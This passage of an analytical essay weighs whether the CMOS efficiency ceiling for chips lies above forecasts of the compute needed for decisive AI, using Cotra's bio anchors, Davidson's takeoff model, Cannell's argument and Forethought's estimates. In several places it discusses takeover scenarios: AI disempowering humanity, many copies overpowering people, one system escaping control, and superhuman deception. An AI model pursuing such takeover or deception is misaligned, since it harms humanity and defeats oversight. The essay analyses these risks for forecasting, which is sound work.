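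AI could speed up that research too. Mamaluy and colleagues propose training machine-learning models on quantum-mechanical simulations of transistors, using the models to search quickly through possible designs, and then checking the best candidates with full simulations. Engineers would still have to make the devices, measure how much they vary and learn to produce billions of them with few defects. A batch of advanced wafers takes months to pass through a factory, and a new process often needs new machines and buildings.

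At TSMC's stated saving per generation, the 150-fold reduction in energy per switch would take 14 generations. That is 42 years at three years per generation, or 21 years if AI halves the time each one takes. At one generation a year, which would leave little time for building factories, it would still take 14 years. Reaching the ceiling within a few years would require much larger savings per generation as well as shorter generations. AI might find such savings, but a processor design that is four times better on paper is weak evidence that it will.

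### When efficiency is worth buying

Chips cost so much more than their electricity that buyers have had little financial reason to pay for efficiency alone. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion and needed 300 megawatts. That is $35,000 and 1,500 watts per chip, including the other equipment. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, five years of electricity at full power costs about $6,600 per chip. A chip with the same speed that used half the power would save $3,300, so it would be worth only about 9% more. Five years of electricity would cost as much as the hardware only if the price rose to 53 cents per kilowatt-hour.

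Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the launch price of each year's fastest NVIDIA GPU grew by 23% a year between 2007 and 2025, while its power rating grew by 9% a year. Electricity has therefore become a smaller share of the total cost of buying and running each chip.

When a company cannot get more power, halving the power per chip lets it install twice as many chips on the same site. Suppose that one Colossus chip produces $80,000 of value over five years and costs $41,600 including electricity, for a profit of $38,400. Two chips that each use half the power would earn the same total profit even at $57,500 apiece before electricity. The company could pay 64% more for the efficient chip, compared with 9% more when power is not limited. This extra premium grows with the value of the computing and disappears if the chips earn no more than they cost.

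The speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, while their energy efficiency grew 1.34-fold, so their power demand roughly doubled every year. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if this continues, the leading system of 2030 will need 9 gigawatts, and they expect power to become the main constraint on growth. Companies can partly avoid this constraint by spreading a cluster over several sites. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes networks from Google, Cisco and Marvell that connect data centres in different regions. The cost of building and connecting another site limits how much a buyer would pay for efficiency.

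If progress slowed, electricity would matter more, even where power was plentiful. Companies replace AI chips after a few years largely because newer ones are much better. If they kept a $35,000 chip for 15 years, its electricity would cost about $19,700, so halving its power use would save 28% of the chip's price. Chips might also become cheaper once manufacturers could no longer offer large improvements. Running them slowly at low voltage, which makes little financial sense today, would then become more attractive.

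## Whether the ceiling lies above the computing thought decisive

A limit on chip efficiency matters strategically only if it keeps AI from reaching some important capability. Here that capability is decisive AI, meaning AI that gives itself or whoever controls it an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. Nobody knows how much computing that would take, but forecasters have estimated the computing needed for milestones that may come close, such as AI that can do all the mental work people do.

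Those estimates run from about 10^28 to 10^41 operations, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. The central estimate of the CMOS efficiency ceiling is only about 2.5 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of a present-day data centre. At a given amount of power, most values in the range are therefore either achievable with today's chips or out of reach even at the ceiling. But several of the more plausible estimates fall in between, and for those it matters how much more efficient chips can become.

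### How much computing it might take to train

The best-known estimates come from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computing needed to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For most of her estimates, she multiplied three quantities:

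training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. H is the horizon, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of these horizon-length trials needed in training, and it grows with roughly the 0.8th power of the number of weights.

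Cotra based F on the human brain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report on the brain's computing power, which she cites, puts the number of synapses at 10^14 to 10^15, each firing 0.1 to 2 times a second. That is 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and she assumed that an artificial network would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP/s. At the usual ratio of operations to weights, such a network would have about 3 × 10^14 weights.

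The horizon is the largest source of uncertainty. If a model can learn from feedback about every 32 seconds (the middle of her short range), F × H is 3 × 10^17, and one trial per weight brings the total to 10^32 FLOP. If it has to learn skills that take months to show results, such as running a research project, the total rises to about 10^37 FLOP.

Cotra considered three other biological comparisons. The lifetime anchor starts from the computing a brain does in its first 32 years, which is about 10^24 operations at 10^15 a second. Cotra's median estimate is 10,000 times higher, partly because engineers rarely match nature's efficiency at a first attempt. The genome anchor assumes a model with only as many weights as there are bytes in human DNA. The evolution anchor counts the computing done by all our ancestors' nervous systems, at roughly 3 × 10^24 operations a second for about a billion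 years. One gigawatt of chips at the CMOS ceiling would be slightly faster than that, so it would need nearly as long to match the total.

Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) built on this work to model how quickly AI could automate the economy. It assumed that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that training AI to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value, would take 10^32 FLOP. Davidson thinks that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, it could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. That makes 10^36 FLOP the closest thing to a published threshold for decisive AI. This threshold is rough because Davidson says his framework cannot predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, and either might be decisive much earlier.

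Davidson is not sure of the number either. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he calls 10^36 "pretty large" and considers 10^31 as an alternative. Later models don't provide independent support for the number. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the training requirements in both Davidson's model and GATE, the economic model that uses the CMOS ceiling, come from Cotra's method.

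All these figures assume 2020 algorithms, but algorithms have since improved much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that their forecasts of spending and FLOP per dollar were close, but that they expected about 30% algorithmic progress a year when the actual rate was about 200%. At 200% a year, the same amount of computing achieves about 700 times as much after six years, compared with about five times as much at 30%.

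### Converting the ceiling into these units

NVIDIA's 100-megawatt site is rated at 1.4 × 10^21 FP4 operations a second, so one gigawatt at the same efficiency would provide 1.4 × 10^22 a second, or 4.4 × 10^29 in a year. At the ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule, one gigawatt would provide 4.7 × 10^24 a second, or 1.5 × 10^32 in a year. The ceiling figures assume that the whole gigawatt reaches the arithmetic circuits, with none used for cooling or memory.

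The table shows how many gigawatt-years training would take under each estimate. The medians for Cotra's anchors come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the percentages are the weights in her report. She kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The third column divides the second by 700 to allow for better algorithms, and the last two columns are calculated from the result.

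| Estimate | FLOP, 2020 algorithms | FLOP, 2026 algorithms | Gigawatt-years today | Gigawatt-years at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime (5%) | 10^28 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 0.00003 | under 0.000001 |
| Davidson, all tasks, low alternative | 10^31 | 1.4 × 10^28 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| Cotra, short horizon (20%) | 10^32 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
| Davidson, 20% of tasks | 10^32 | 1.4 × 10^29 | 0.3 | 0.001 |
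| Cotra, genome (10%) | 10^33 | 1.4 × 10^30 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Cotra, medium horizon (30%) | 3 × 10^34 | 4 × 10^31 | 100 | 0.3 |
| Davidson, all tasks | 10^36 | 1.4 × 10^33 | 3,200 | 10 |
| Cotra, long horizon (15%) | 10^37 | 1.4 × 10^34 | 32,000 | 100 |
| Cotra, evolution (10%) | 10^41 | 1.4 × 10^38 | 300 million | 1 million |

With 2026 algorithms, anchors holding 25% of Cotra's weight need less than one gigawatt-year on today's chips. Anchors holding another 40% would need less than one gigawatt-year only on chips at the ceiling, and the remaining 35% would need more even then. With 2020 algorithms, the shares would be 5%, 20% and 75%. Six years of better algorithms have therefore changed the shares more than reaching the ceiling would.

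This treats each anchor as a single number, although Cotra gave each a wide distribution. It also applies the same 700-fold gain to all of them. Algorithms that predict text more efficiently may not help as much with learning to manage a project over several months, so 700-fold is probably too high for the long-horizon anchor.

The ceiling matters most for Davidson's main estimate of 10^36. Meeting it with 2026 algorithms and chips would take 3,200 gigawatt-years of electricity, close to what the world generates in a year. With chips at the ceiling, it would take 10 gigawatt-years, which a few very large data centres could use. If the estimate is about right and algorithms stopped improving, better chips would make an otherwise impossible project feasible, though still expensive.

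### How precision, utilisation and power change the answer

These figures assume FP4 arithmetic at peak speed, which no real training run achieves. The next table shows how much computation one gigawatt-year would allow with other number formats, at 40% of peak speed, and with a ceiling of 10^15 FP4/J, which is easier to defend than the published one. The last two columns show what Davidson's main estimate would require in each case.

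| Assumption | Operations per gigawatt-year, today | At the ceiling | Gigawatt-years for all tasks, today | At the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4, full speed | 4.4 × 10^29 | 1.5 × 10^32 | 3,200 | 10 |
| FP4, full speed, lower ceiling | 4.4 × 10^29 | 3.2 × 10^31 | 3,200 | 45 |
| FP8, full speed | 2.2 × 10^29 | 3.7 × 10^31 | 6,500 | 40 |
| FP8, 40% of full speed | 9 × 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^31 | 16,000 | 100 |
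| FP16, full speed | 5 × 10^28 | 9 × 10^30 | 28,000 | 150 |

Moving from the first row to the FP8 run at 40% of full speed raises the power needed five- to tenfold, which is enough to change the result for two of the anchors. The short-horizon anchor would take 1.6 gigawatt-years on today's chips instead of 0.3, and the medium-horizon anchor would take about 3 at the ceiling instead of 0.3. Training runs also usually last months instead of a year, and a 100-day run needs 3.7 times as much power for the same total energy.

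More power can compensate for any of this. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average, so 100 gigawatts is about 3% of the total. That is far more than any AI developer uses, but a rich country that considered the goal vital could probably build that much generating capacity over several years.

A realistic run using one gigawatt for 100 days in FP8, at 40% of peak speed, gives 2.4 × 10^28 operations. With six years of algorithmic progress, that is worth about 1.7 × 10^31 FLOP in Davidson's 2020 units. This is a sixth of what he thought necessary for AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks, and one 60,000th of what he thought necessary for all of them. Chips at the ceiling could reduce the 60,000-fold gap by a factor of 170, and more power or better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of 350. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would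 supply that 350 in a little over five years, or close the whole gap in about ten. At its recent pace, chip efficiency would take at least 15 years to reach the ceiling, so algorithms could close the gap before then.

That projection depends on algorithms continuing to improve at the same rate, which they may not. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, and Davidson's model allows for a shortage of computing to slow that research. A ceiling on chip efficiency could therefore slow algorithmic progress too.

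The ceiling also conflicts with Cotra's assumption that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. In her example, DeepMind's AlphaStar took 10^23 FLOP and about $1 million to train, which implies a starting point near 10^17 FLOP per dollar and an end point near 10^23. If the chips were free and electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough at the ceiling for 10^22 FP16 operations or 1.7 × 10^23 FP4 operations. Her end point is therefore impossible in FP16 and barely possible in FP4, unless electricity becomes much cheaper. This has little effect on her median date of about 2050, because her price trend requires only 4 × 10^20 FLOP per dollar by then.

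### How many workers a gigawatt could run

Millions of copies of a trained model working together could be decisive even if a single copy would not be. The computing needed to run one copy is easier to estimate than the computing needed to train the model. If each copy needs Cotra's figure of 10^16 FLOP/s to think at human speed, the number of copies a gigawatt can run depends only on efficiency.

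| Efficiency | Copies per gigawatt | Power per copy | Electricity per hour at 10 cents/kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today, fast replies to each user | 6,000 | 170 kW | $17 |
| Today, FP16 at full speed | 160,000 | 6 kW | $0.60 |
| Today, FP4 at full speed | 1.4 million | 710 W | $0.07 |
| Ceiling of 10^15 FP4/J | 100 million | 10 W | $0.001 |
| Ceiling of 4.7 × 10^15 FP4/J | 470 million | 2 W | $0.0002 |

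The first row uses the measured efficiency of a Vera Rubin rack writing 300 tokens a second for each user, which is about half a percent of the rack's peak efficiency. Efficiency can therefore vary about 200-fold depending on how busy the chips' arithmetic units are, and that is almost as much as the distance to the ceiling. A large workforce of identical models, served together, would probably be much more efficient than the first row assumes.

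Running enough AI copies to replace all of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers is a demanding test. At 10^16 FLOP/s per copy, this would take 2,600 gigawatts with today's chips at full FP4 speed, about three quarters of the world's electricity. At the ceiling it would take about 8 gigawatts, or 36 at the lower ceiling. AI workers can work around the clock, so perhaps a quarter as many would be enough. Davidson found that the computing needed to run AI rarely held back automation in his model, because any project able to train such a system would already own many chips.

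Present models use far less computing than the 10^16 FLOP/s Cotra assumed. DeepSeek-R1 performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so at four tokens a second, about reading speed, it needs 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s, or about 30,000 times less. In the fast-reply test, the rack read about eight prompt tokens for every token it wrote, so only about a ninth of its arithmetic went into writing. At that rate, one gigawatt is enough to write 96 million tokens a second, or 24 million such streams, and to read their prompts. DeepSeek-R1 cannot replace a skilled worker, and newer models often think at length before they act, which uses more tokens per task. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes models completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check. If models much smaller than the brain can already do that, 10^16 FLOP/s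 is probably more than at least some valuable work needs.

Peak arithmetic speed is an imperfect measure of how many AI agents a data centre can support. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's new index of inference capacity includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Memory and these links can keep improving after energy per operation stops falling.

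### Cannell's argument from wires and the brain

Jacob Cannell thinks physical limits make a sudden takeover by AI unlikely. He was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that AI could kill everyone and expects a hard takeoff, in which an AI slightly smarter than people improves itself by many orders of magnitude in a short time. Yudkowsky has also said that the brain is about six orders of magnitude less efficient than thermodynamics allows, which would leave much room for better hardware. Cannell argues that the brain is close to the practical limit, and that GPUs are within one or two orders of magnitude of theirs.

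He estimates that a reliable bit takes about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 50 times the Landauer limit. He treats a wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each of which uses that much energy to pass on a bit. This gives 0.1 to 0.2 picojoules per millimetre, close to what real chip wires use. He models a synapse as an analog multiplier with 8-bit precision, which needs about 6,000 electronvolts, or 1 femtojoule, per operation. At 10^15 operations a second, the brain's synapses would need at least 1 watt, and its wiring about as much again. The whole brain runs on about 20 watts, so on this view its efficiency could improve only about tenfold.

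*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a computer can recover most of that energy and has to release only the Landauer minimum as heat. Digital logic could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers for less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's analog figure. Moving information has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to launch it can be recovered when it slows down. Light and superconductors can also carry signals with little loss.

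Cannell replied that he had meant conventional computers, which do not recover their signal energy, and that almost nobody is working on computers that do. He agreed that he should have stated the restriction to conventional computers more consistently. His critic is right about the thermodynamics, but Cannell is closer to right about the chips that companies can build now, because ordinary CMOS turns all its signal energy into heat and the best measured saving from a reversible test chip is less than twofold.

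His numbers also leave more room for improvement than his conclusion implies. His minimum of 1 femtojoule for an 8-bit multiplication is close to the 0.85 femtojoules per FP8 operation at the CMOS ceiling. A Rubin chip uses 103 femtojoules, so both figures allow a roughly 100-fold improvement. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.245 volts would also cut the wire estimate eightfold, so that estimate is not a fixed minimum.

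The brain's energy efficiency falls between that of present chips and the ceiling. At 10^15 operations a second on 20 watts, the brain performs 5 × 10^13 operations per joule, about five times as many as a Rubin chip in FP8. The published FP8 ceiling is about 24 times the brain's figure, and the lower ceiling is about five times it. These comparisons could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because nobody knows how many operations a synaptic signal is equivalent to. They still suggest that CMOS could become more efficient than the brain, but by far less than six orders of magnitude.

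The weakest part of Cannell's case is the inference from efficient hardware to a slow takeoff. An AI might improve itself by finding better algorithms, without changing the energy per operation. Cannell answers that the brain's algorithms are also close to efficient, but he accepts that this argument is weaker and less quantitative. The 200% annual gains since 2020 show that artificial networks, at least, had a lot of room for improvement.

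Other critics reply that efficiency hardly matters, because someone with a human-level AI can run many copies of it. An AI that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts and use $2 of electricity an hour, which is less than the minimum wage in most rich countries. It could be useful, or dangerous in large numbers, without becoming more efficient. One participant in the discussion of the rebuttal said that an AI developer could make more GPUs.

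Cannell objected in 2023 that this takes time, because NVIDIA did not yet make a million high-end GPUs a year. That objection no longer holds. By January 2026 the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 does about 10^15 FP16 operations a second, so the January stock could run 15 million brains by Cannell's count, or 1.5 million of Cotra's larger models.

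Whether that is enough to be decisive depends on how good each copy is. A million average workers would not overpower eight billion people, but a million copies of an excellent researcher might if they shared everything they learned and thought many times faster than a person. Large numbers of copies therefore weaken Cannell's argument considerably, but they don't establish that a takeover is possible at today's efficiency.

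### Chips as one of three routes

Forethought treats chip technology as one of three ways to increase effective compute. Better chips could add about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, or six if they approached the Landauer limit. Better software could add about 12, and making more chips could add about five using energy available on Earth. Capturing all the Sun's energy would add nine more. These gains multiply, so their orders of magnitude add.

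| Routes available | Orders of magnitude, chips near the Landauer limit | Orders of magnitude, chips stop at the CMOS ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 12 | 12 |
| Software and chip technology | 18 | 14 |
| Software, chip technology and production on Earth | 23 | 19 |
| The same, with all the Sun's energy | 32 | 28 |

If these figures are roughly right, the CMOS ceiling would remove four of the 23 orders of magnitude. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about speed. He expects less than a year between AI that matches human professionals and AI that far surpasses them, mainly because the former would speed up software research more than tenfold. That would leave little time for new generations of chips to make a difference.

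The software estimate is the largest of the three and has the least evidence behind it. Forethought assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, five orders of magnitude more than the 10^24 for a human lifetime. It then adds four to ten more orders of magnitude because people learn from mediocre data and evolution did not find the best possible brain. The 10^29 was an extrapolation from earlier models and is probably too high for 2026. The world's stock of AI chips in January would have needed 78 days at full FP16 speed to do that much computing. If leading training runs use ten times less, the software route shrinks only from 12 orders of magnitude to 11. The estimate depends much more on the four to ten orders of magnitude beyond human learning, which are mostly a guess about algorithms nobody has found.

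The production estimate has a different problem, which is that it includes everything physics permits, even what nobody would build. Forethought assumes that AI's share of the world's electricity could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. About 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface, and the world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity. Even if the 3,000-fold increase applied only to electricity, 20%-efficient panels would have to cover more than half of the Earth's surface, counting the oceans.

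The first few steps are realistic, however. The 15 million H100-equivalents of January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). That is about 0.3% of the world's electricity, so a 30-fold increase would bring it to about a tenth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate it would rise 240-fold in six years, whereas energy efficiency would take at least 15 years to improve that much. Because chips are also becoming more efficient, power demand rises more slowly than computing power, but over the next few years the number of chips will probably matter more than their efficiency.

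A 30-fold increase in electricity for AI would be hard to repeat. If chips had also reached their efficiency ceiling by then, the total supply of computing could grow only as fast as people could build power stations. Software would be the only remaining source of rapid progress, and Forethought's conclusion would depend almost entirely on its least certain number.

### A ceiling shared with rivals

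Whether an advantage is decisive depends on what others have. Physical limits apply to everyone, so a company or country with the most efficient chips would lose that lead once its rivals reached the same ceiling. After that, each side's supply of chips and electricity would determine who had more computing.

That supply is already very uneven. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one. Chip efficiency could improve by a much larger factor than that before reaching the ceiling. A leader that achieved most of that gain first would have a far greater advantage than the United States has now, even with the same number of chips. In practice, manufacturers improve efficiency in small steps and sell the results to many customers, so a lead of that size would require a secret breakthrough in manufacturing.

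A ceiling on chip efficiency makes a permanent lead in hardware less likely but does little to prevent a sudden lead in software. Algorithms can spread within days if someone publishes or steals them, but a developer can also keep them secret and apply them to all its chips at once. A tenfold improvement in algorithms would outweigh a sevenfold difference in hardware.

### Whether institutions set the pace

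Some researchers doubt that the amount of computing is the main constraint. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than technical progress will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

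Medicine is one of their examples. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. More efficient chips would not shorten a trial. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to work on how institutions could speed up testing, by changing their rules or replacing some trials with simulations, instead of treating the delay as fixed.

They also question whether AI can soon take over AI research, which any self-improving system would have to do. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, leading AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. Redwood Research's findings also suggest such a gap. The software tasks that AI can complete half the time are about 20 times longer for easily checked projects than in a widely used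 test by the evaluator METR. If open-ended work needs something other than more computing, training estimates in FLOP measure the wrong thing, and knowing the ceiling would do little to help predict when decisive AI might arrive.

Davidson's model gives a sense of how strong such bottlenecks could be. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers with no additional machines or buildings would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise the world's economic output only about sixfold, because existing factories and equipment would still limit most of the economy.

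The argument from institutions is strongest for benefits that depend on many people adopting AI. It is weaker for decisive advantage, which might need only one government or company to use AI well, or one AI system to escape control. Breaking into computer networks does not require the victims to reorganise their work, and a developer that automates its own research can skip most of the regulators, customers and committees that slow down a hospital. The evidence about research agents could also become outdated as models improve, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as that happens.

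If the broader economy adapts to AI slowly, chips could approach their efficiency ceiling before society has finished adapting to the AI it already has. Efficiency could reach the published ceiling in the 2040s, while redesigning a hospital system or a body of law can take decades. Slower progress in chips would then delay new capabilities but not most of their effects.
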